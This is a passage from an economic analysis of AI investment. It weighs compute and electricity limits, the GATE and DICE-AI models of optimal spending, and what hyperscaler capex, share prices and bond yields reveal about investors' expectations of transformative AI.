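| Electricity will be the first limit, then chips | Chips were the tighter limit by 2026 |
| American AI data centres will grow from 3 gigawatts in 2023 to about 30 in 2030 | Patel expected American data centres to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026 alone |
| AI chip production will grow 30–100% a year | Advanced packaging capacity roughly doubled in 2025 and should grow about 43% in 2026 |
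| Packaging and HBM will limit chip production, and wafers probably won't | Packaging and then HBM ran short, but 3 nm wafers did too |

The power estimate was probably much too low. Growth from 3 to 30 gigawatts is about 47% a year after the study's rounding, which would add only about 3 gigawatts in 2026. Patel's 20 gigawatts is a forecast, and some of that capacity may arrive late, but even a quarter of it would exceed those 3 gigawatts. Epoch AI based its estimate on what utilities and independent analysts expected, and deliberately assumed that nobody would build more. It also noted that a company willing to pay for new power stations could get far more electricity with three to five years' notice.

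The chip estimate did better. Packaging growth has stayed within the predicted range, and the study was right that packaging and memory would run short. It didn't predict how quickly 3 nm wafers would become scarce, although it mentioned that AI could eventually take over TSMC's most advanced processes. Its electricity prediction was for 2030, so it could still be right about the order of the limits if chip supply catches up with demand before electricity supply does.

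### Do larger projects slow growth?

In a later essay using figures from mid-2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would slow because bigger projects have longer lead times. It defined lead time as the time between planning a project and putting it to use.

| What a developer needs | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
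| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The last two figures are how much compute a developer would have to buy before the industry needed to upgrade or build a fab to supply it, not the price of the fab. Overall, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

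The second part of the argument is that investors prefer to increase spending in steps, looking at the results of each before paying for the next, because nobody knows how much a model trained with a thousand times more compute would earn. As lead times grow, investors have to wait longer for those results. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI calculated that longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

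That five-year delay depends heavily on investors waiting. At 2.2-fold growth, each year's project is larger than the last by 0.34 orders of magnitude, so it takes about 0.34 years longer. Reaching $1 trillion takes a little over five such steps. If each project starts only after the previous one has finished, the delays add up to roughly

0.34 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) ≈ 5 years.

If investors instead keep placing orders on the old schedule, the delays overlap, and OpenAI would reach $1 trillion less than two years late. Growth still slows, because projects ordered a year apart arrive 1.34 years apart. Compute therefore grows 1.8-fold a year while orders grow 2.2-fold. The slowdown is smaller if lead times rise less steeply. Epoch AI thinks a tenfold increase could plausibly add only four months, in which case compute would grow about twofold a year.

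Firms could avoid even this slowdown by ordering earlier. They can apply for permits before they have raised the money, and put up several buildings at once. Construction can also go much faster than usual: xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI accepts that these measures are possible but doubts they will be enough to prevent a slowdown.

Ordering early makes mistakes more expensive. If projects take three years and a company wants to keep growing 2.2-fold a year, each project it orders must be more than ten times the size of the one it has just finished. It must place the order before seeing any results from the projects in between. A company that is confident in AI may accept that risk, but one that is unsure will wait, and its growth will slow.

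So far, AI developers' growth has sped up. OpenAI's spending on compute, for example, is on course to roughly triple in 2026. This is only weak evidence against the argument that supply responds slowly, because a developer can rent data centres that other companies began building years earlier, as Anthropic did with Colossus. Renting doesn't add to the world's total stock of AI computing power, which has recently grown a little more slowly than it did in 2025.

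## How much would it be worth spending if AI could automate most work?

The supply of AI computing power responds slowly, so anyone who wants more of it quickly has to pay extra. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of automation and how much sooner the extra spending would bring it. Potlogea and Ho put the total pay of the world's workers at about $50 trillion a year, and Epoch AI used $60 trillion in its 2024 study. If AI could do all of that work, getting it even slightly earlier might repay a very large outlay.

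### A calculation from wages

Suppose that full automation would otherwise arrive in 20 years, and extra spending now brings it forward by one year. The world gains one more year of AI labour, worth $50 trillion. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that is worth

$50 trillion ÷ 1.05^20 ≈ $19 trillion today.

The spending may fail, and investors keep only part of the gain if it succeeds. The most they should pay is therefore the $19 trillion multiplied by the chance of success and by the share of the gain they would keep.

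| Chance of gaining a year | Worth to society | Worth to investors who keep 10% | Worth to investors who keep 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $19 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $570 billion |
| 50% | $9.4 trillion | $940 billion | $280 billion |
| 10% | $1.9 trillion | $190 billion | $57 billion |
| 1% | $190 billion | $19 billion | $6 billion |

Spending an extra $1 trillion, roughly the world's current annual AI capex, would be worthwhile for society if it had a better than 5% chance of success. Investors who kept a tenth of the gain would need a better than 53% chance. Those who kept 3%, the share Nordhaus found that past innovators kept, would lose money even if success were certain.

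The discount rate matters a great deal over 20 years. At 10%, closer to what a cautious investor might demand, the $19 trillion falls to $7.4 trillion.

Wages are also a rough measure of what society gains. If AI did everyone's work and people produced nothing else, the $50 trillion would mostly pass from workers to the owners of AI, and the world would be no richer apart from the extra free time. Society would gain the full amount only if AI added to what people produce. But AI could supply far more labour than the existing workforce, which would make it worth more than $50 trillion a year.

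In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated the value of automation without using wages, by asking how much consumption people would give up to get it sooner. It assumed that consumption stays flat until automation and is unlimited afterwards. With a 2% discount rate, bringing automation forward from 30 years away to 20 would be worth 26% of consumption every year until it arrives, or nearly $5 trillion a year for the United States. Epoch AI called these assumptions aggressive. With a 5% discount rate, the same formula gives 17%. With a one-in-ten chance of success and a 2% rate, it gives 2.6%, or about $480 billion a year.

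### How GATE works

Both calculations take the number of years gained as given. GATE, a model from Epoch AI, calculates how spending changes the date of automation. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes much the same loop as Davidson's. Investment buys effective compute, which automates tasks and raises output, and part of that output pays for more investment.

Investment can go into hardware (chips, fabs and data centres), hardware research or software research. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only new purchases. About 30% of the computing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

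Buying hardware quickly costs more per unit, which is how adjustment costs enter the model. If x is the new hardware as a fraction of the existing stock, then at the default settings the buyer pays

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) ÷ 8x

times the ordinary price.

| Hardware added in a year, as a share of the stock | Cost compared with the ordinary price |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
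| 200% | 39 times |

The next step is to work out how much automation a given amount of compute allows. Each tenfold increase in training compute automates the same additional share of tasks until AI can do them all. If automation started to spread at 10^32 effective FLOP and finished at 10^36, each tenfold increase would automate a quarter of the tasks that weren't already automated at the start. Extra inference compute can partly make up for a smaller training run. In one of the paper's examples, using 100 times more inference compute on a task extends what a model can do as much as ten times more training compute would.

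Automation raises output, but the tasks still done by people limit how much. A hospital with unlimited AI diagnosis still needs nurses, so more diagnosis eventually adds little. Economists call this a Baumol effect. The table shows the most that output could rise under GATE's default settings if AI labour were unlimited in the automated tasks and the stock of other capital did not change.

| Share of tasks automated | Output if displaced workers stop working | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
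|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 3.1 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 45 times |

If nobody changed jobs, unlimited AI labour in half of all tasks would only double output. This limit on output disappears as AI approaches full automation, so the last tasks are extremely valuable to automate.

An imaginary planner controls the world economy. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital and the three kinds of AI investment, and divides compute between training and inference. The planner tries to maximise the well-being people get from consumption over time, with future well-being discounted at 5% a year. Doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar by 63%, which gives the planner a reason not to impoverish people today for the sake of much richer people later.

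### The $25 trillion result

According to Potlogea and Ho, the planner in the GATE model would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or about 24% of gross world product (GWP). An earlier summary, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), gave a default figure of 20%, or nearly $20 trillion. By comparison, the five largest US spenders had a combined capital expenditure of $381 billion in 2025, and Davidson's ceiling on world AI spending was 10% of GWP.

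The world saves about 27% of its output, so AI investment would use nearly all the money that now pays for houses, roads and factories unless people consumed much less. The planner accepts this sacrifice before AI produces much because the later payoff is large.

Most of the $25 trillion might not buy any extra equipment. Suppose the world's AI hardware was worth $300 billion at the start of 2025 and the planner spent the whole $25 trillion on adding to it. By the adjustment-cost formula, this would buy hardware that would ordinarily cost only about $600 billion, nearly tripling the stock. The remaining $24 trillion would be the cost of expanding so quickly. The actual stock also roughly tripled in 2025, at a tiny fraction of that cost, partly because AI companies could take chipmaking capacity from other buyers.

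GATE's formula therefore seems to have greatly overstated the cost of expanding from a small base. The $25 trillion is better evidence of how much a planner would pay for speed than of how many data centres the world should have built.

Potlogea and Ho tested two possible reasons why actual investors spent so much less. The first is that a company can't capture all the benefits of its research, because rivals learn from it. They represented this by making the planner act as though each dollar of research had the effect of ten cents, which barely changed investment in 2025. The second is uncertainty, which they represented as a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks. With both changes, optimal investment fell from 24% of GWP to about 15%, so uncertainty accounted for nearly all of the fall.

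The research change probably made little difference because extra research money has a weak effect in GATE. Doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10%, so a planner has little reason to put trillions into research. The planner also still received the full benefit of every chip, so the result doesn't show what happens if competition between AI companies passes most of that benefit to customers.

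The uncertainty was also mild, since even in the bad case AI automates 30% of the world's work, far more than many economists expect. An investor who gave full automation a 5% chance instead of 50% would presumably invest much less.

### Why companies and society would choose differently

The planner counts the benefits to everyone (the social return), while a company counts only its own profit (the private return). The GATE paper uses a planner partly to avoid guessing how AI markets will work, and acknowledges that this leaves out market power and competition between laboratories.

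Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion and provides services worth $300 billion to customers, but competition limits its revenue to $90 billion. Society would gain $200 billion, but the company would lose $10 billion and so would not build it. American consumers pay much less for chatbots than the chatbots are worth to them, which suggests that this problem is real.

Competition can also make companies spend too much. Suppose a developer spends $100 billion to release a model three months before its rival. It wins $150 billion of profit that the rival would have earned, while customers gain $20 billion from having the model sooner. The developer gains $50 billion overall, but society is $80 billion worse off. Similarly, replacing workers can be worth more to an employer than to society if those workers can't find other jobs.

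A finding that society should invest $25 trillion is therefore not evidence that companies would profit from doing so. It also does not show that companies are spending too little on every kind of project, because some of their spending may only move profits from one company to another.

### Is GATE too optimistic or too cautious?

GATE assumes that AI can eventually do any task if it has enough effective compute. In its summary, Epoch AI notes that the model lets software replace people even in work that would need robots, and calls the default investment result unrealistic partly for that reason. Epoch AI advises against treating the model's outputs as precise predictions.

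The model's growth forecast is a stronger reason to doubt the $25 trillion investment figure. By default, the model has the world economy growing 23% in 2027, compared with the usual 3% or so. Potlogea and Ho consider this extremely unlikely. Both figures come from the same simulation, in which the planner spends so much because automation pays off so quickly.

Potlogea and Ho combined the research and uncertainty changes with a third cautious assumption, that workers never move out of automated tasks. World growth still reached 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks. The general prediction of faster growth is therefore more robust than the forecast for 2027, but all three changes keep the assumption that full automation is possible.

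In a review for Epoch AI, *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median expectation. He thought the model in effect ignored AI that works faster or better than people, which might speed up research or the building of fabs. It also seemed to leave out the compute that developers spend on research experiments. Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper, so he may have missed some details. He did think GATE was better than earlier models at representing how AI revenue pays for more fabs.

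Faster progress could raise or lower the amount worth spending on hardware. If AI made fabs quicker to build, each dollar would buy more chips and a larger investment could be worthwhile. But if AI could improve itself mainly through better software, the world might reach full automation with fewer chips than GATE's planner buys.

Potlogea and Ho answered critics on both sides. Sceptics say GATE leaves out robots, market power and the slow spread of new technology. Some AI researchers say it leaves out rapid self-improvement in software, and it also omits productivity growth from sources other than AI. Potlogea and Ho concluded that nobody should be highly confident that explosive growth will happen, or that it won't. They were also reluctant to keep adding obstacles until the model gave a result people found believable.

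Their case for moderate confidence about growth is reasonable, but the errors may not cancel out just because the criticism comes from both sides. For instance, the need for robots could delay the payoff by many years, and faster software progress could reduce the number of chips needed. Both would lower the optimal spending on hardware in 2025.

They also listed reasons why investors might hold back, including future regulation, heavy taxes on AI profits and a tendency to expect life to go on as normal. They took the gap between $25 trillion and actual spending as some evidence that the world was investing too little, but accepted that investors might see flaws in the model that they themselves had missed. A gap that large is at least as much evidence against the model. The conclusion that the world should spend more is easier to believe than the $25 trillion figure, because even the simple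 wage calculation can justify trillions of dollars of spending by society when the odds of success are modest.

### A second model with slower growth

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, reached much lower long-run figures with DICE-AI, which adds an AI sector to DICE, Nordhaus's model of the economy and climate. As in GATE, a planner chooses how much to invest. In the model, AI makes the rest of the economy more productive and gradually shifts work from people to machines.

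They considered one future in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and another in which it resembles an industrial revolution.

| DICE-AI results | AI like earlier information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person by 2100 (1.8% without AI) | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Optimal AI investment in 2100, weak climate policy | 3.3% of output | 5.1% of output |
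| Optimal AI investment in 2100, warming kept below 2°C | 3.7% of output | 12.7% of output |

DICE-AI's result differs from GATE's mainly because DICE-AI never comes close to full automation. Even in the industrial-revolution case, capital owners' share of income rises from 30% to at most 40%, so workers still earn most of the world's income. The payoff from investing is therefore smaller. The 4.1% growth rate is an assumption about AI, which Ye and colleagues chose to match past industrial revolutions.

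The figures are also for different years. Optimal AI investment in DICE-AI starts high, falls and then rises again. Early investment raises productivity growth, but new ideas become harder to find, so the planner cuts back. Later, the gains from replacing labour with machines build up, so the planner invests more.

Early spending in the industrial-revolution case may be nearly as large as GATE's. Ye and colleagues report the planner's 2025 spending on cutting emissions and the ratio of that spending to AI investment. Dividing the spending by the ratio gives about $20 trillion of AI investment, though rounding leaves a range of $14–30 trillion. The same calculation for the more modest future gives about $4 trillion, with a range of $2–9 trillion. DICE-AI includes no extra cost for expanding quickly, so an early burst of spending is more attractive in the model than it would be in practice.

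Even in the modest future, where AI's productivity gain over the decade to 2030 is only half of Acemoglu's central estimate, the planner devotes about 2% of output to AI in 2050 and 3.3% in 2100. Actual AI capex is almost 1% of gross world product. A society could therefore have reason to spend more than it does now without expecting explosive growth. But the planner captures every benefit and knows in advance how well AI will work, so the result is a poor guide to what private investors should do.

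### How costs to others change the answer

Ye and colleagues included the cost of climate change, which AI investors mostly impose on other people. With weak climate policy, AI adds 0.1°C of warming by 2100 in the modest future and 0.8°C in the industrial-revolution one. The resulting costs cancel out about a fifth of AI's benefits in the first case and about a quarter in the second.

In DICE-AI, stricter climate policy increases the optimal amount of AI investment. Limiting warming to 2°C prevents damage that would have shrunk the future economy, which makes AI more valuable. Reducing emissions across the economy also costs the model's planner less than giving up AI. A well-chosen carbon tax cuts the loss to 4% of AI's benefits in the modest future and 1% in the other.

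Neither model includes the risk that AI itself causes a catastrophe. Potlogea and Ho mention only that the case for more investment must be weighed against the harm AI development might do to others. A small increase in the risk of catastrophe could outweigh the benefit of automating work sooner.

Suppose that a fully automated economy would produce $160 trillion a year, which is today's $110 trillion plus the $50 trillion from the wage calculation. At a 5% discount rate, all its future output would be worth $3,200 trillion at the time automation arrived. Getting there a year earlier is worth $50 trillion, or

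$50 trillion ÷ $3,200 trillion ≈ 1.6%

of that total. If hurrying added more than 1.6 percentage points to the chance of losing everything, it would not be worthwhile even if it were free. Counting the lives lost as well as the output would make the acceptable increase smaller still.

If the risk of catastrophe is the same whenever automation arrives, it matters less for timing. Automating a year earlier then means giving up a guaranteed $110 trillion of output for a chance of $160 trillion. On output alone, that is worthwhile unless the chance of catastrophe is above 31%. The best speed therefore depends heavily on whether extra time would make AI safer.

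Companies have little financial reason to make this calculation. Shareholders can lose no more than they have invested, so most of the cost of a catastrophe would fall on other people. This encourages private investors to spend more than is good for society. But they also can't capture all of AI's benefits, which encourages them to spend less. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

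If safety research or better security can reduce the risk cheaply, the best policy may resemble the carbon tax in DICE-AI, with more money for prevention and little or no cut in AI investment. If slowing progress is the only way to reduce the risk, optimal investment is lower and could be below what companies already spend.

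## What do investment and asset prices show about investors' expectations?

Companies spend far less on AI than GATE's imaginary planner would, but economists can work backwards from companies' actual spending to what those companies seem to expect, a method called revealed preference. For example, someone who pays $1 for a lottery ticket with a $50 prize presumably thinks the chance of winning is above 2%. This inference fails if the buyer enjoys gambling or has misread the odds, and inferences from investment data have the same weakness.

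### From capex to productivity

In the model that Wachter and Wachter use, the economy has an AI sector and a sector for everything else. Each produces

output = productivity^(2/3) × capital^(1/3).

Occasionally the AI sector's productivity jumps, while the other sector's does not.

Wachter and Wachter assume that investors in AI want a 15% return and that AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year, so $100 of equipment must bring in $40 a year to be worth buying. Extra equipment earns less than the equipment a company already has, so companies keep buying until the last $100 of equipment brings in only $40 a year.

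If productivity doubles, each extra $100 of equipment earns more than $40 until the company has doubled its capital. The amount of capital companies want therefore rises in proportion to productivity. The required return affects that amount, but not the percentage by which it rises when productivity jumps. So if companies want 2.7 times as much capital, they must think that AI has become 2.7 times as productive.

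In the simple case, the jump takes everyone by surprise just before 2024 and companies adjust within a year. Wachter and Wachter assume that the five largest spenders' $155 billion of capex in 2022 was just enough to replace worn-out equipment. At 25% wear, that implies a stock of $155 billion ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion. If productivity multiplies by J, the companies need a stock of 620 × J. Three-quarters of the old stock is still usable in the first year, and they must then replace a quarter of the new stock in each of the next three years:

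total spending = 620 × (J − 0.75) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × J.

Actual and forecast capex for 2024–27 totals $2,452 billion. Solving for J gives

J = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7.

About half of the $2,452 billion only replaces equipment that wears out during the four years. Brightman (2026), in *When will AI be both powerful and profitable*, similarly calculates that more than half of hyperscalers' projected 2026 capex replaces obsolete hardware. The formula already accounts for this, so the replacement spending does not inflate the 2.7.

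The starting point is less certain because hyperscaler capex includes spending unrelated to AI, which makes its level hard to interpret (Federal Reserve, 2026). If AI accounted for a third of capex in 2022 and three-quarters from 2024 to 2027, the same formula gives a jump of about 5.5. Rising chip prices don't make the companies look less optimistic, because a company that pays more for each chip must expect more from it.

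Another assumption probably makes 2.7 too high. Wachter and Wachter treat all the spending as a response to a jump that has already happened, but companies also build in the hope of future improvements. If companies already saw a 50% chance of another jump of the same size within a year, their spending would imply that the first jump was about 1.9.

### What the jump adds to GDP

The AI sector, as the model defines it, produced about 3.1% of US output before the jump. Multiplying that output by 2.7 brings the sector to about 8% of the economy and adds roughly 5% to GDP. Even this gain is far above Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity.

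Wachter and Wachter then add a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and the same again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | AI's share of output | Added to GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% |

The paper's introduction gives about 40 percentage points for the singularity scenario, but the abstract, tables and conclusion give 58, which is correct. Three jumps multiply the AI sector's output by about 19.5, raising it from 3.1% to about 60% of the original GDP, a gain of just under 58 percentage points. A small further increase in capital accounts for the rest.

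Only the 5% comes from investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% for the later jumps because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so the 20% and 58% show what would happen if more jumps came and are not evidence that companies expect them.

For the years after 2030, the paper estimates the chance of a jump from share prices. In May 2026 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had a dividend yield of 1.06%. Shareholders who want a real return of about 8% must therefore expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A jump adds 169% to productivity, so an average of 7% needs a yearly chance of

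7% ÷ 169% ≈ 4%.

This is a rough estimate. The 8% is the sum, rounded up, of a 2.7% yield on inflation-protected government bonds and an assumed 5% for the risk of holding shares. If shareholders wanted only 3% for the risk, the chance would be 2.7%. The calculation also attributes all dividend growth to AI, although most companies in the index have other sources of growth. Some companies buy back shares, which raises the dividend on each remaining share even if the business doesn't grow.

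If the chance of a jump is 4% a year, 44% of the simulated paths from 2030 to 2050 contain no jump. In the moderate scenario, AI still adds an average of 30% to GDP by 2050, because a few paths with several jumps raise the average.

### Why companies might spend without expecting a jump

The 2.7 measures what AI can do only if managers judge AI correctly and are trying to maximise their companies' value. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers could be collectively too optimistic, as managers were about fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. They write that the build-out will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history" if the jump never comes.

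Rivalry is harder to rule out. Companies that each expect to win most of the AI market will together build more than the market can use, just as customers' overlapping forecasts can overstate the demand for chips.

To test this, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as though it expected to be the only survivor. Every company's spending still implied a large jump. But the formula gives the same result whether a company expects better AI or expects to take its rivals' business. The last column shows how much each company would need to grow to replace all five at their 2022 size, measured by capex, if AI did not improve.

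| Company | Jump implied by its spending | Growth needed to replace all five |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2.0 times | 2.4 times |
| Meta | 2.5 times | 5.0 times |
| Alphabet | 3.1 times | 5.0 times |
| Microsoft | 3.6 times | 6.5 times |
| Oracle | 6.1 times | 31 times |

Each company is expanding by less than it would need to replace the other four, so rivalry could in principle explain all of the spending. It probably explains only part of it, because no company plausibly expects to take over every rival's business, and much of Amazon's 2022 capex was for warehouses. The calculation for separate companies does not show how large that part is.

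Fear of being left out of AI can have the same effect. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion thinks that staying out of AI would give it a 10% chance of losing everything. It should be willing to spend up to $200 billion to remove that risk, even on data centres that earn nothing. In the model, the $200 billion would look like evidence of higher productivity. Brightman similarly argues that, historically, very high capex has sometimes protected a company's competitive position without creating value for its investors.

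Managers may also want to run a larger company or be remembered for building advanced AI. Shareholders have limited power to stop them when a founder controls most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Wachter and Wachter point out that managers' preferences can reduce investment too, since some managers dislike risk or prefer a quiet life.

Cheap finance explains much less of the expansion. If the return investors require fell from 15% to 10%, the last $100 of equipment would need to earn $35 a year instead of $40. In the model, companies would then want 22% more capital, and the implied jump would fall from 2.7 to 2.2. The required return would have to fall to about −4% to explain the whole expansion, but real interest rates have risen during the build-out.

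Spending may also understate what companies expect. They could not buy all the chips they wanted in 2026, and a company with market power may hold back investment to keep its prices high. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* calls the spending a good measure of AI firms' beliefs but notes that the results depend on assumptions about market power and the chance of further jumps. The spending is better evidence that companies see a profitable opportunity than that they expect a particular rise in productivity.

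### The interest-rate test

Interest rates provide a test of investors' expectations that depends less on the motives of five companies. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) starts from the fact that people save partly to have money when they will need it more. People who expect to be much richer in ten years, or to have died by then, have less reason to save now. If many people think this way, borrowers must offer higher interest rates to attract savings.

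The usual formula, known as the Ramsey rule, is

real interest rate = impatience + growth ÷ σ,

where σ measures how willing people are to let their consumption rise or fall over time. The real rate is the interest rate after inflation. With impatience of 1%, σ equal to 1 and growth of 1% per person, the real rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. A yearly risk of extinction works like extra impatience, so a 2% risk adds about two percentage points.

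Share prices are harder to interpret than real interest rates, which rise with both expected growth and the risk of extinction. Faster growth raises future profits, but the higher interest rates that come with it make those profits worth less today. A risk of extinction lowers share prices.

Chow and colleagues also checked whether real rates and growth move together in practice, using inflation-protected bonds from several countries, and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. When forecasters expected faster growth over ten years, real rates tended to be higher. But the data come from ordinary times, when growth expectations change by fractions of a percentage point, so applying the relationship to 30% growth is a very large extrapolation.

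Long-term rates can also stay low when investors think explosive growth is possible but not likely. Suppose the real rate is normally 2%, and investors see some chance that growth will jump to 30% in 20 years. A 30-year bond would then cover 20 years at 2% and perhaps ten years at 31%. Averaging the bond's value over the two outcomes gives these yields:

| Chance of 30% growth from year 20 | 30-year real yield |
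|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

A payment in 30 years is worth almost nothing to someone who will be enormously rich by then, so nearly all of the bond's value comes from the scenario without explosive growth. A 20% chance of explosive growth therefore lowers the bond's price by about a fifth, which raises its yield by only 0.7 percentage points a year over 30 years. Low rates are thus good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but only weak evidence that they dismiss the possibility.

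Other objections concern the link between growth and saving. Uncertainty lowers real rates, because people save more when they might end up poorer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept a version of this objection, saying that people may want to save for valuable new products that growth brings, such as treatments that don't exist yet. Growth that enriches everyone equally also wouldn't make people less keen to save if they care mainly about keeping up with their neighbours. Extinction risk would still raise rates in both cases, although someone who fears a catastrophe may keep saving in case it doesn't happen.

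### What interest rates show in late 2026

When Chow and colleagues first published the argument in early 2023, 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly wrong about it.

Real rates have risen since then. The yield on inflation-protected US government bonds (TIPS) measures them directly because the bonds' payments rise with prices. The 10-year TIPS yield was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*), and Lange (2026) gives a similar figure in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*. The yield on ordinary 10-year bonds rose by 0.90 percentage points in a year, all of it from the real yield (Vizer, 2026, *10-Year Treasury Yield History*). In September, Chinn (2026) had found in *Is It Real?* that most of the rise since February was in real rates.

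If σ is 1, a rise of 0.9 points could mean that investors expect growth to be 0.9 points faster over the next ten years. That would be a large change in an economy that normally grows at 2–3% a year, but far less than explosive growth. Halperin, one of the three who proposed the test, discussed longer-term rates in an interview recorded on 31 March (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026)). The 30-year real rate was then 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. Halperin thought this was nowhere near what investors would demand if they believed what many people in San Francisco believe about AI, but also that rates could not reliably distinguish 5% growth from the usual 2–3%.

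AI may not be the cause of the rise in Treasury yields. The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models and found that expected short-term interest rates explain much of it, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026). Investors might expect higher short-term rates because they expect stronger growth or think the central bank will fight inflation harder. AI companies' own borrowing is another possible cause. Halperin thought in March that this borrowing was probably already raising rates, and mentioned a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. Rates can therefore rise because a few companies are optimistic about AI, even if their lenders are not.

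### How bond yields move when new models come out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines bond yields around the release of major AI models, to separate the effect of AI from everything else that affects bonds. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Under the interest-rate test, yields should rise if the releases made investors expect faster growth.

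On average, some long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points around AI model releases and were still lower six weeks afterwards. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some models.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts. The median forecast date for general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 that looked like good news about AI progress.

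To check whether this could be chance, they compared the results with 5,000 sets of random dates. In a second test, they kept the release dates in order but shifted them against the bond data. That test leaves out releases after 7 July 2025 because it needs 199 trading days of bond data after the last release. The table gives the probability of such a large change in yields if releases had no effect, after allowing for the number of bonds they examined.

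| Releases and test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| Releases up to 7 July 2025, shifted dates | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| 17 with faster progress, random dates | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Faster progress, up to 7 July 2025, shifted dates | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 with slower progress, random dates | 97.6% | 74.4% |

The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter period and much weaker for the longer one. The direction of the result stayed the same when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any three releases, controlled for other economic news and looked at each period separately.

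The releases are so close together that it is hard to separate their effects. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so nearly every trading day that year falls within 30 trading days of several releases. To separate them, the statistical method assumes that the effects of different releases add up. The size of the effect is also hard to explain, because thirty permanent falls of 0.1 points would have lowered yields by three points in three years, and yields did not fall that much. Either the effects faded after six weeks or other forces pushed yields back up.

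Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model implies that each release led investors either to lower their forecast of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points or to lower their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, these changes would add up to 1.5 and 2.9 points respectively. Andrews and Farboodi consider the figures surprisingly large, and it would be odd for signs of faster AI progress to make people expect slower growth. A lower estimated chance of extreme outcomes can't explain everything, because ordinary bonds gained value relative to inflation-protected ones. Either outcome would make both kinds of bond worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect their relative prices.

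Several other explanations allow yields to fall while expected growth rises. In one model, AI enriches people who own shares, while workers who hold safe bonds expect to become poorer and so save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the model's results, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Another explanation is that wealthy people save more of their income, so they may buy more bonds if AI makes them richer.

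Faster growth would also make US government debt easier to repay. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that yields fell because investors considered the debt safer. Wachter and Wachter estimate that two extra percentage points of annual growth could reduce US debt from 120% of GDP to about 65% over 30 years, and lower yields by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US default, which should have fallen if safer debt were the main reason for the lower yields.

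Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developers can run or license, and rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. If a model's openness affects who profits from AI, explanations based on wealth fit this pattern better than a simple change in expected growth does. Investors apparently consider AI important enough to affect government bonds, but the fall in yields doesn't show whether they expect AI to speed up growth.

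### Why companies and bondholders can seem to disagree

Heavy AI investment does not require large changes in interest rates. The AI sector is a small part of the economy, so in the moderate scenario a 2.7-fold jump in its productivity adds only 0.8 percentage points a year to economic growth until 2030. Wachter and Wachter also calculated how a 4% yearly chance of further jumps would affect rates of return. The table shows their results for moderately risk-averse people.

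| Size of the AI sector | Safe real interest rate | Extra return on risky assets |
|---|---|---|
| No AI jumps | 3.63% | 0.39% |
| Moderate scenario | 3.81% | 0.42% |
| Transformative scenario | 4.00% | 0.55% |
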